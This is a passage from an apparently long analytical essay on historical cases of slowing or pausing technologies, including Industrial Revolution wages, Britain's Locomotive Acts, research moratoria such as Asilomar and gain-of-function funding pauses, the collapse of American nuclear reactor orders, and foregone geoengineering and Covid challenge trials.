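The rioters' experience raises the question of whether workers in general gained from the machines. In 1845 Friedrich Engels, later Karl Marx's co-author, wrote that British industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, finds that he was largely right about the preceding decades. Output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living, rose by 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen's annual growth rates show that the worst period for wages was the early nineteenth century:

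| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

In Allen's model, inventions increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners invested much of their profit in more machines and buildings. Once capital had caught up with the new technology, wages rose along with output. Other economists put more weight on bad harvests, the wars with France and tariffs that kept food expensive.

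Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes how far wages lagged behind output per worker. He corrects the growth in output per worker from 46 to 39 percent. The 12 percent rise in wages comes from one set of estimates, and Allen's own index of living costs gives a rise of 18 percent. Two other sets of estimates give 35 and 46.5 percent, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either.

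Crafts also rejects the idea that workers' share of national income fell. That share depends on wages relative to the price of everything the country produced, including cotton cloth for export, which was getting much cheaper. Adjusted for those prices, wages rose by 65 percent between 1780 and 1850, more than output per worker, which rose by 54 percent. Crafts estimates that labour's share rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, while Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4 percent. In Crafts's figures, profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents.

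Whether slower mechanisation would have helped workers depends on which account is right. If Crafts is right, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly while the population was growing fast, and fewer machines would probably have made the average worker poorer. On Allen's account, a slowdown might have protected some wages at first, but it would have reduced the profits that paid for later growth.

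Neither set of averages describes the people whom machines replaced. Kishtainy notes that mechanical spinning at first raised handloom weavers' wages, because cheap yarn increased the demand for cloth. Power looms then left many weavers working 18-hour days as their pay collapsed. A slower change would have given them more time to leave the trade, whatever its effect on the averages.

### The Locomotive Acts

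Britain's treatment of steam vehicles is the usual example of a government siding against a machine. In the 1830s, inventors such as Goldsworthy Gurney and Walter Hancock ran passenger steam carriages. The trusts that maintained the main roads often charged these carriages very high tolls. A parliamentary committee heard in 1831 that the toll between Liverpool and Prescot would be £2 8s. for a steam carriage and 4s. for a stagecoach. The committee thought the vehicles safe and recommended fairer tolls, but Parliament did not act. By about 1840, two decades before the first Locomotive Act, breakdowns, tolls and railway competition had ended nearly all the services.

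| Year of Act | Speed limit in the country | Speed limit in towns | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 mph | 5 mph | At least two people in charge; national rules on tolls |
| 1865 | 4 mph | 2 mph | A crew of three, one of whom walked at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag |
| 1896 | 14 mph, which officials cut to 12 | The same | Light vehicles under three tons no longer needed a person on foot |

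An 1878 amendment reduced the distance the walker had to keep ahead of the vehicle to 20 yards and dropped the national requirement for a flag. The red flag was therefore a national requirement for only 13 years, and that requirement ended before petrol cars existed.

Around the time of the Act of 1865, complaints about steam vehicles mainly concerned traction engines, the heavy steam engines that hauled loads and farm machinery. These frightened horses and damaged roads and bridges that local people had to repair. Popular histories often blame the Act on lobbying by railway companies and stagecoach owners. Both had reason to want it, but there is little direct evidence that they influenced it, and railways had already driven most long-distance coaches out of business.

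The Act hardly affected traction engines with heavy loads, which rarely went much faster than 4 miles an hour, but it was ruinous for passenger vehicles. A 40-mile journey that took four hours at the old limit now took ten, and a man had to walk the whole way.

French experience suggests that the market for steam carriages was small even without such a law. Amédée Bollée built several good ones from 1873 and drove one from Le Mans to Paris in 1875, but few people bought them. This evidence is not conclusive, because Britain had more steam engineers than France, and those engineers might have developed lighter engines if they had been able to sell them at home.

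The case against the Acts is stronger for the petrol car. Karl Benz patented his in 1886, and French firms were selling cars regularly by 1891. British law still treated any car as a locomotive, and in 1895 magistrates in Surrey fined the inventor John Henry Knight after he drove his own car on the road. Enforcement was uneven, and in the summer of that year Evelyn Ellis drove an imported French car 56 miles across southern England at more than twice the legal speed without being stopped. But few manufacturers would have built a business that relied on uneven enforcement, and regular British production began only around the time of the 1896 Act.

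The law can therefore account for about five years of Britain's late start, or ten at most. Other causes contributed, including the dealings of Harry Lawson, a company promoter who had lobbied for the 1896 Act. He bought up patents and sold shares in overvalued motor companies, several of which soon failed. Investors became wary of the whole industry, much as happened in the Brush collapse of 1882.

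The delay did not last. Britain had about 8,000 private cars in 1904 and more than 130,000 in 1914. Germany, where Benz had invented the car, never had a red flag law like Britain's. But German blacksmiths, horse breeders and railway investors formed a coalition against cars, and Mokyr notes that by 1914 Germany made and owned far fewer cars than Britain did.

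## Temporary moratoria on research

Scientists and governments have sometimes paused research, intending to restart it once they understood the danger better or had agreed on rules. Guilds and machine-breakers, by contrast, generally wanted to keep a machine out for good, so the research pauses are closer in form to the six-month halt that an open letter asked of AI developers in 2023. The best known is the one biologists imposed on themselves in 1974.

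### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called to object, and Berg put off that part of the work. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer joined genes for resistance to two antibiotics and inserted them into *E. coli*. Scientists who heard about this at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991), and the Academy turned to Berg.

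In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. The first gave bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only for care. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. The eleven signatories admitted that they had few data and that the pause might mean losing some worthwhile research.

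The scientists whose letter called for the pause had no power over anyone else. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped his own experiments and argued for tighter limits, while the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson called the letter pompous. Many others protested, yet the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Compliance was probably easier because few groups could do such work yet, and most American ones depended on money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

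### The Asilomar meeting

Berg chose about 150 scientists from 13 countries, who met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sixteen journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, another organiser, warned in his opening remarks that if the scientists could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, refused to sign his own group's report and insisted on stricter conditions for work with animal viruses. On the third evening, lawyers explained how courts might hold the scientists liable for accidents, and Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to reach an agreement of their own. The next morning, the scientists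 voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people opposed the full statement.

The pause had lasted seven months, but the scientists did not simply go back to work as before. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched experiments to four levels of containment:

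| Risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists could assess accurately and expected to be very small | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New kinds of organism that were unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat | Restricted access, no sucking up liquids by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
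| Moderate | A real chance of creating a harmful organism | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
| High | Possible severe harm to people or the environment | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

The weakened bacteria were strains that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory, so an escape would do little harm. The organisers expected these strains to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude". Some experiments still had to wait, including those that used DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, those that used genes for toxins, and those that grew cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

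### The guidelines and their relaxation

An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. In June 1976 Fredrickson, by then the director of NIH, issued full guidelines (NIH 1976), which applied at once to NIH's own laboratories and everyone it funded. They assigned each experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. P1 required ordinary good practice, and P4 required the precautions used for the deadliest known pathogens. EK1 allowed a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a strain altered so that only one bacterium in 100 million would be likely to survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required that this be proven by feeding the bacteria to animals.

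*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) explains that other federal agencies soon imposed the same rules on the researchers they funded, while most companies followed them voluntarily. Many politicians wanted more regulation. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills in Congress between 1976 and 1979, none of which passed. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held angry hearings about work at Harvard and MIT and set up its own committee to inspect laboratories.

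The guidelines were less effective than the pause. In 1977 a team in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with a carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one. In 1978 a Harvard team had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England to try to clone the human insulin gene, and stray rat DNA ruined the experiment. The company Genentech avoided the strictest containment rules by building the gene artificially and, with a California hospital, became the first to produce human insulin in bacteria. The rules had shifted work to another method, though it is hard to see what harm this did.

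NIH eased the rules from the start of 1979, because no experiment with *E. coli* had caused harm. It lowered the requirements twice more in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted most work with the standard laboratory strain, which about 80 percent of studies used. Baltimore and another scientist proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 in 1982 to keep them compulsory for institutions that received NIH money.

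No epidemic has come from this research. The guidelines may have prevented one, but laboratories kept working safely after NIH relaxed them, which suggests that the danger was small to begin with. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, conclude that the early fears were greatly overstated, yet they regard the process as a remarkable success because scientists could loosen the rules as they learned more. The pause delayed a narrow class of experiments by seven months. The guidelines probably slowed research more, since some researchers spent years competing for space in the few high-security laboratories.

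### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept three large subjects entirely or almost entirely off the agenda, including biological weapons. Baltimore said at the start that the meeting would not discuss them, although he thought recombinant DNA might be the most powerful technology for making them. Cobb (2025) reports in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that one working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military uses, but the organisers left this out. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret weapons programme that used the technique. A stronger statement would probably have changed little, because the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and ignored it.

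The second omission was commerce. Cobb (2025) recounts in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg discovered that Stanford and the University of California had secretly applied for a patent on a basic technique. If the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

The public was also absent. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter demanding that the pause continue until the public had a say, but the meeting never formally discussed the letter. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that such scientific self-regulation protects researchers' independence for a while but breeds distrust later. The fights in Congress and Cambridge support his argument, although some people would surely have objected to the research no matter who had attended.

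A broader meeting might not have reached agreement. For the 50th anniversary in February 2025, about 300 people from six continents, including activists, artists and social scientists, gathered at Asilomar to discuss biotechnology. They could not agree on a single statement, or even one for each theme, so they published 27 appeals, each needing support from only a tenth of the participants. They condemned biological weapons but hardly discussed research that makes viruses more dangerous. Michigan Public (2025) gives another reason a second Asilomar is hard to imagine: the tools for altering genes are now cheap and widely available.

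### The bird flu pause of 2012–2013

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. A US advisory board first asked two journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work, then reversed its advice.

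In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. The idea came partly from the recombinant DNA pause, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. Nobody could enforce the pause, and it lasted a year. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) ended it because some governments had reviewed their rules and others were close to doing so. The paper told scientists in countries that had not decided, including the United States, to keep waiting.

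How soon scientists could resume work on modified H5N1 viruses depended on who funded them. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait for the American rules. These came out in February 2013. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) lists seven conditions that a project had to meet to get funding. Epstein thinks the most important was that the virus could also arise by natural evolution, since otherwise scientists would be creating a danger that might never have existed.

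The pause was weak because the people who wanted to resume the work decided when it was safe. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and critic of such research, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because no one independent had weighed the risks against the benefits.

### The US funding pauses

In 2014, American federal laboratories mistakenly shipped live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous. But the White House responded that October by stopping funding for projects likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air.

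The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and agencies could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security. It initially stopped 21 projects, but NIH later let ten continue. Two public conferences, a contractor's study of risks and benefits, and a report from the advisory board followed. In December 2017, after 38 months, the health department adopted a review process above the level of the funding agency, and NIH lifted the pause.

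Scientists still disagree about whether NIH was right to decide in 2016 that the pause did not cover experiments it was funding on hybrid bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China. The pause also did not cover privately funded research. Epstein notes that later American policies, up to 2024, had the same gap and that closing it would take new regulations or a new law.

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials wrote a new policy, which was due in 120 days but took more than a year. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the new policy covers all pathogens and permanently denies federal money to seven kinds of research, such as work that helps a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. The policy also rules out funding for "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images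 of life's normal molecules. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for five years.

The pause on these kinds of work has become an open-ended refusal to fund them. Forty suspended projects remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation find the wording too vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out too lax as well as too severe. The 2014 pause was narrower, naming three kinds of virus and the changes that worried officials.

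### Heritable gene editing

Scientists can now edit the DNA of a human embryo, and a child born from it would pass the changes on to their own children. The technique CRISPR made such editing far easier after 2012. In March 2015 several groups of researchers asked colleagues not to start pregnancies with edited embryos. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington, chaired by David Baltimore, declared that it would be irresponsible to start such pregnancies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

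The summit could not enforce its conditions, and nobody was responsible for deciding when they had been met. Some countries had their own laws. In the United States, Congress used a spending bill to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of heritable gene editing, and it has repeatedly renewed the ban.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited this, but he had raised his own money and evaded supervision, and his team had forged ethics documents. A third child was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

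Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, so others did not rush to copy him. But the experiment showed the weakness of relying on professional disapproval. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, proposed that governments commit to a pause of perhaps five years. Each country would then be free to permit particular uses after consulting the public. Other scientists objected that a moratorium would be hard to lift and would not stop a rogue researcher.

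In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. As professional bodies, they could not bind clinics or companies. In the same year, investors backed American start-ups that hoped to develop safe embryo editing. Cobb notes that heritable editing is illegal in most countries. These laws probably restrain companies more than any call for a moratorium does, though a company could still look for a country without such a law.

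### The nuclear test moratorium

The biologists mostly knew each other and often shared a funder, but the United States and Britain were military rivals of the Soviet Union when all three stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and the three governments were starting talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November, after the talks had begun, and then stopped.

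The halt in nuclear testing had no treaty or inspectors to enforce it. President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to suspend tests for a year at a time, and at the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume but promised to give notice first. Each side monitored the other with seismographs and air samples. These methods detected large explosions above ground, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspections on Soviet territory, but the Soviet government regarded most of these as spying.

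France, which had joined neither the halt nor the talks, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It began on 1 September and carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Soviet scientists must have spent months preparing such a long series while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests in April 1962.

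The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain went 34 months without a nuclear test between 1958 and 1961, but they made up for much of the missed testing afterward. There were 178 nuclear tests worldwide in 1962, the most in any year, compared with 116 in 1958. Weapons laboratories had kept designing bombs during the halt, which created a backlog of untested designs, a form of overhang.

The same three governments signed a treaty in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions without inspections. They could not agree on how many inspections to allow for underground tests, so those stayed legal. The signatories kept to the treaty, which greatly reduced fallout, although France and China did not join and tested in the open air for years. It did much less to slow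 the arms race, because the signatories moved their tests underground.

### Which pauses held

| Pause | Scope | Who could enforce it | Exit condition | Length | Known breach | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Two types of experiment | Nobody formally | Better knowledge of the hazards or a way to contain them | 7 months | None | Containment rules, then NIH guidelines |
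| Bird flu, 2012–2013 | Making H5N1 spread more easily in mammals | Nobody formally | 60 days at first, then national reviews | 12 months | None | US conditions for funding |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–2017 | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | US funding agencies | A new US policy | 38 months | None, but ten exemptions | Review by the health department |
| Gain-of-function funding, from May 2025 | "Dangerous" work on any pathogen | US funding agencies | A new US policy | Over a year | None | No federal money for seven kinds of research |
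| Heritable gene editing, from 2015 | Pregnancies with edited embryos | National authorities in some countries | Proven safety and broad public agreement | No end set | He Jiankui, 2018 | National laws, including a criminal one in China |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | All test explosions by three states | Nobody | A treaty | 34 months | Soviet tests in November 1958 | Renewed testing, then the treaty of 1963 |

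The clearest difference between the pauses with no known breach and those that were broken is that researchers in the first group needed money or approval from the same few institutions and would have struggled to publish forbidden work. He Jiankui had avoided that kind of supervision. No higher authority could hold the Soviet Union to its pause, and each side in the Cold War could gain an advantage by resuming nuclear testing first.

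Researchers also tended to comply when a moratorium was narrow. Berg's colleagues could study other genes while they waited, and flu researchers could study other aspects of the virus. The successful pauses are therefore weaker evidence than they first seem, because researchers had to give up so little. However, the request about edited embryos was also narrow, and it was not followed.

Moratoria were also easier to maintain when others could detect a breach. Governments kept to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty partly because an atmospheric nuclear test was almost impossible to hide, whereas a fertility clinic can edit an embryo in private.

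A fixed end date did not ensure that a pause ended on time. The bird flu pause lasted six times as long as planned, and officials missed the 120-day deadline set in 2025 by months. The recombinant DNA pause ended on time because those who proposed it had also called for a meeting where scientists would decide what to do next.

Six cases are too few to show which of these features mattered most. The selection is also biased, because people remember Asilomar and forget proposals that nobody adopted. No government adopted the five-year moratorium proposed in 2019 in its original form. The nuclear moratorium is the only case here in which rivals gave up something they considered vital to their security, and it ended with a record number of tests.

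## Bans and opposition that lasted for decades

Most of the research pauses ended within about three years. Other technologies have met opposition that lasted for decades, which casts doubt on the common claim that nobody can hold back a useful technology. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg discusses a more careful version of that claim, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture. It holds that unless research stops altogether, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that technology could provide. Since the conjecture sets no date, it is compatible with very long delays. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, except between 1917 and 1923, and many Canadians did not live to see the ban end. The ban was largely the result of lobbying by the dairy industry.

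### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities ordered an average of 23 nuclear reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated and promoted nuclear power, forecast a capacity of 825 to 1,500 gigawatts by 2000. Actual capacity in 1994 was 99 gigawatts, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. Utilities placed the last order of that era in 1978, and they never finished any of the reactors ordered after 1973.

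By the end of September 1974, utilities had already put off building 70 reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The slowdown in reactor construction therefore began before the accident that people often blame for it, the partial meltdown of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counts 100 reactors that utilities had cancelled by the end of 1982, or 45 percent of all the nuclear capacity they had ordered. The utilities often gave more than one reason:

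| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | About half |
| Difficulty raising money | 44, including 5 for this reason alone |
| Changing rules and licensing delays | 37, none for this reason alone |
| Other sources of power had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused permission | 6 |

Weak demand can't be the whole explanation, because utilities cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units over the same period. Reactors were the obvious projects to drop because they cost more, took longer to build and had less predictable budgets. Regulation made all three problems worse, so it probably mattered in more than 37 cases. But a utility that had managed a project badly had an incentive to blame the regulator.

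Nuclear reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. These figures come from *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of case studies in which the research group AI Impacts looks for valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) explains how new rules raised costs. Official guides on acceptable design grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and regulators often applied changes to plants already under construction. Engineers then had to redraw plans, and workers had to remove finished work while other crews waited. A 1980 study found that workers on nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week to missing tools and materials, 8 to overcrowding and poor coordination, and nearly 6 to redoing work.

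Some of the rules closed safety gaps. Designers of American reactors had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault. Slow licensing may have had benefits too. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors that spent 10 percent longer under review for their operating licences later had about 4 percent fewer reportable safety events, after allowing for many other differences between plants.

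Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, tried to measure the causes of the rising costs. Indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, made up 72 percent of the increase for one standard design between 1976 and 1987. They studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, in more detail. Direct interference from safety work, such as inspections that interrupted construction, caused about 30 percent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017. The Institute for Progress quotes that figure as if it covered whole plants, but the direct cost of the building was only 3 to 4 percent of the total. Safety probably accounted for more than 30 percent of the building's cost increase, because it also influenced the building's redesign and how people worked on it.

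The industry had expected practice to make reactors cheaper. The usual model is

C = a × x^(−b)

where C is the cost of a new plant, x is the total capacity built so far, and a and b are constants. Each doubling of x then cuts the cost by a fixed share, 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. Solar panels have a positive learning rate. For American reactors, Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate −115 percent, so each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost by 2.15, and three doublings would multiply it by about ten. Costs rose even among reactors of the same standard design.

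Local opponents seldom stopped a nuclear plant by themselves. They defeated the proposed Bodega Bay plant in the early 1960s, and Power Magazine reports that Georgia Power cited both citizen opposition and regulatory changes when it cancelled two reactors in 1974. More often, opponents worked through courts and legislatures. A lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland led to an environmental review for every new reactor, and a 1976 California law blocked new sites until somebody solved the problem of nuclear waste.

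Weak demand and expensive borrowing best explain why reactor orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, since the timing of both fits. Rising costs better explain why orders did not recover. The Three Mile Island accident made recovery harder, because regulators issued no operating licences for ten months and then required changes that added an estimated 10 percent to labour costs and 15 percent to material costs. By 1984 OTA, the technology assessment office of the US Congress, was calling nuclear power "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider".

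Analysts still disagree about how much of this was avoidable. Pielke (2026) argues in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the cost increases were a policy choice, because some countries escaped them. China's nuclear output has grown by almost 800 percent in two decades, while American output has stayed flat. But outsiders have verified few of the cost figures from China, Japan or South Korea. The blogger Austin Vernon calculates that even with the rules and wages of the 1960s and low-interest loans, a new American reactor would go bankrupt competing with gas, wind and solar power. Both could be right, because regulation may have done much to end construction in the 1980s, while cheap gas may have done more to prevent it since.

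### Deaths from other fuels

AI Impacts estimates what the slowdown costs by supposing that new reactors took over 20 percent of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, from coal or gas. It uses death rates that include both accidents and air pollution:

| Fuel | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths a year from 800 terawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 24 |
| Gas | 3 | 2,400 |
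| Coal | 25 | 20,000 |

If the reactors replaced coal, they would also save about $16 billion a year in generating costs and avoid about $30 billion in climate damage. The result depends heavily on which fuel they would have replaced. Coal supplied 45 percent of American electricity in 2010 but only 20 percent in 2022, so the figure of 20,000 fits the present less well than the past. In 1983 the Energy Information Administration thought many of the cancelled reactors would mainly have replaced oil and gas. All these estimates also assume that utilities could have built the reactors at a reasonable price. Still, even the lowest estimate is tens of thousands of deaths over a few decades.

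Germany is easier to judge because it closed reactors that were already running. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, Angela Merkel's government decided to shut all of Germany's reactors, and the last closed in April 2023. A study that AI Impacts cites estimated that closing the first half caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and added $3.4 billion a year in operating and climate costs. It valued the benefits of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents at $0.2 billion.

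Nuclear accidents had different effects in different countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed its four plants by 1990. In a 2011 referendum, 94 percent of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. France had large protests, but its government had announced its reactor programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a debate in parliament. Nuclear power now provides about 70 percent of French electricity.

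By 2026 several countries had changed their policies in favor of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Donald Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rule on new reactors within 18 months, and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. Belgium repealed its phase-out law the same month. According to C3 News Magazine, Constellation Energy plans to reopen the Three Mile Island reactor that the accident did not damage and sell all of the reactor's power to Microsoft.

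The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the nuclear revival benefits almost nobody except AI companies. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that the rush to power AI is undermining nuclear safety rules. The revival supports the view that electricity demand mattered in the 1970s, since utilities lost interest in reactors when demand slowed and regained it when data centres needed more power.

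### Geoengineering and challenge trials

AI Impacts studied two other technologies besides nuclear power, and its estimates of their value are even larger.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year | Local campaigners and regulators |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups |
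| Faster Covid vaccine trials | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives | Ethics review boards |

One geoengineering proposal is to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, which a large country could afford alone. Scientists long treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. That changed in 2006, when Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, wrote in its favour, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

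Researchers planned two outdoor experiments on solar geoengineering after 2010 and carried out neither. A British team cancelled its balloon test in 2012, partly because of a patent dispute. A Harvard team halted a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people. Governments will not use the method without evidence that it is safe, and its opponents have prevented the experiments that could provide it. Opponents have since become less able to stop outdoor releases. An American start-up released small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022, and a British government agency announced funding for small outdoor experiments in 2025.

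The $1–10 trillion figure is close to the total damage expected from climate change, so it holds only if the particles work well and have no more than minor side effects. It is also the benefit to the entire world. A single large country might gain about $10 billion a year, which is much less tempting.

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease naturally. About 38,000 people offered to take part in such trials for Covid, but scientists ran only one, after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts blames the incentives of review boards, which face disgrace for approving a harmful trial but little criticism for blocking a useful one. American law has required these boards since 1974, when Congress responded to scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study.

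The estimate of lives lost is shaky. AI Impacts takes the American death toll of 1.1 to 1.4 million over 25 months and assumes that challenge trials would have shortened the pandemic by two months, which gives about 100,000 lives. A second method, comparing deaths in the years before and after the vaccine arrived, gives only 20,000.

The two-month saving is doubtful. It assumes that researchers could have been ready by July 2020, yet AI Impacts says that preparing a challenge trial takes at least eight months. If they had started preparing in January, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, a two-month trial would have ended in November, the month Pfizer reported its results. The ethicist Alex John London, quoted in *Vaccine Challenge Trials Present Ethical Issues to IRBs, HRPPs*, doubts that such trials would have saved any time, because researchers would still have had to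 test the vaccine's safety in older people. A more favourable study, reported in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, estimates a saving of one to eight months. Researchers could have run a much faster trial by exposing volunteers directly to sick people, but few ethics boards would have allowed that.

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) thinks the main weakness of all three cases is that no single actor could have collected most of the benefits. Cleaner air from nuclear power helps millions of people who pay the utility nothing extra. Pfizer might have sold about as many doses two months later. The cases are good evidence that societies give up large benefits, but weaker evidence that a company or government will give up a large benefit of its own.

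### Genetically modified crops and supersonic flight

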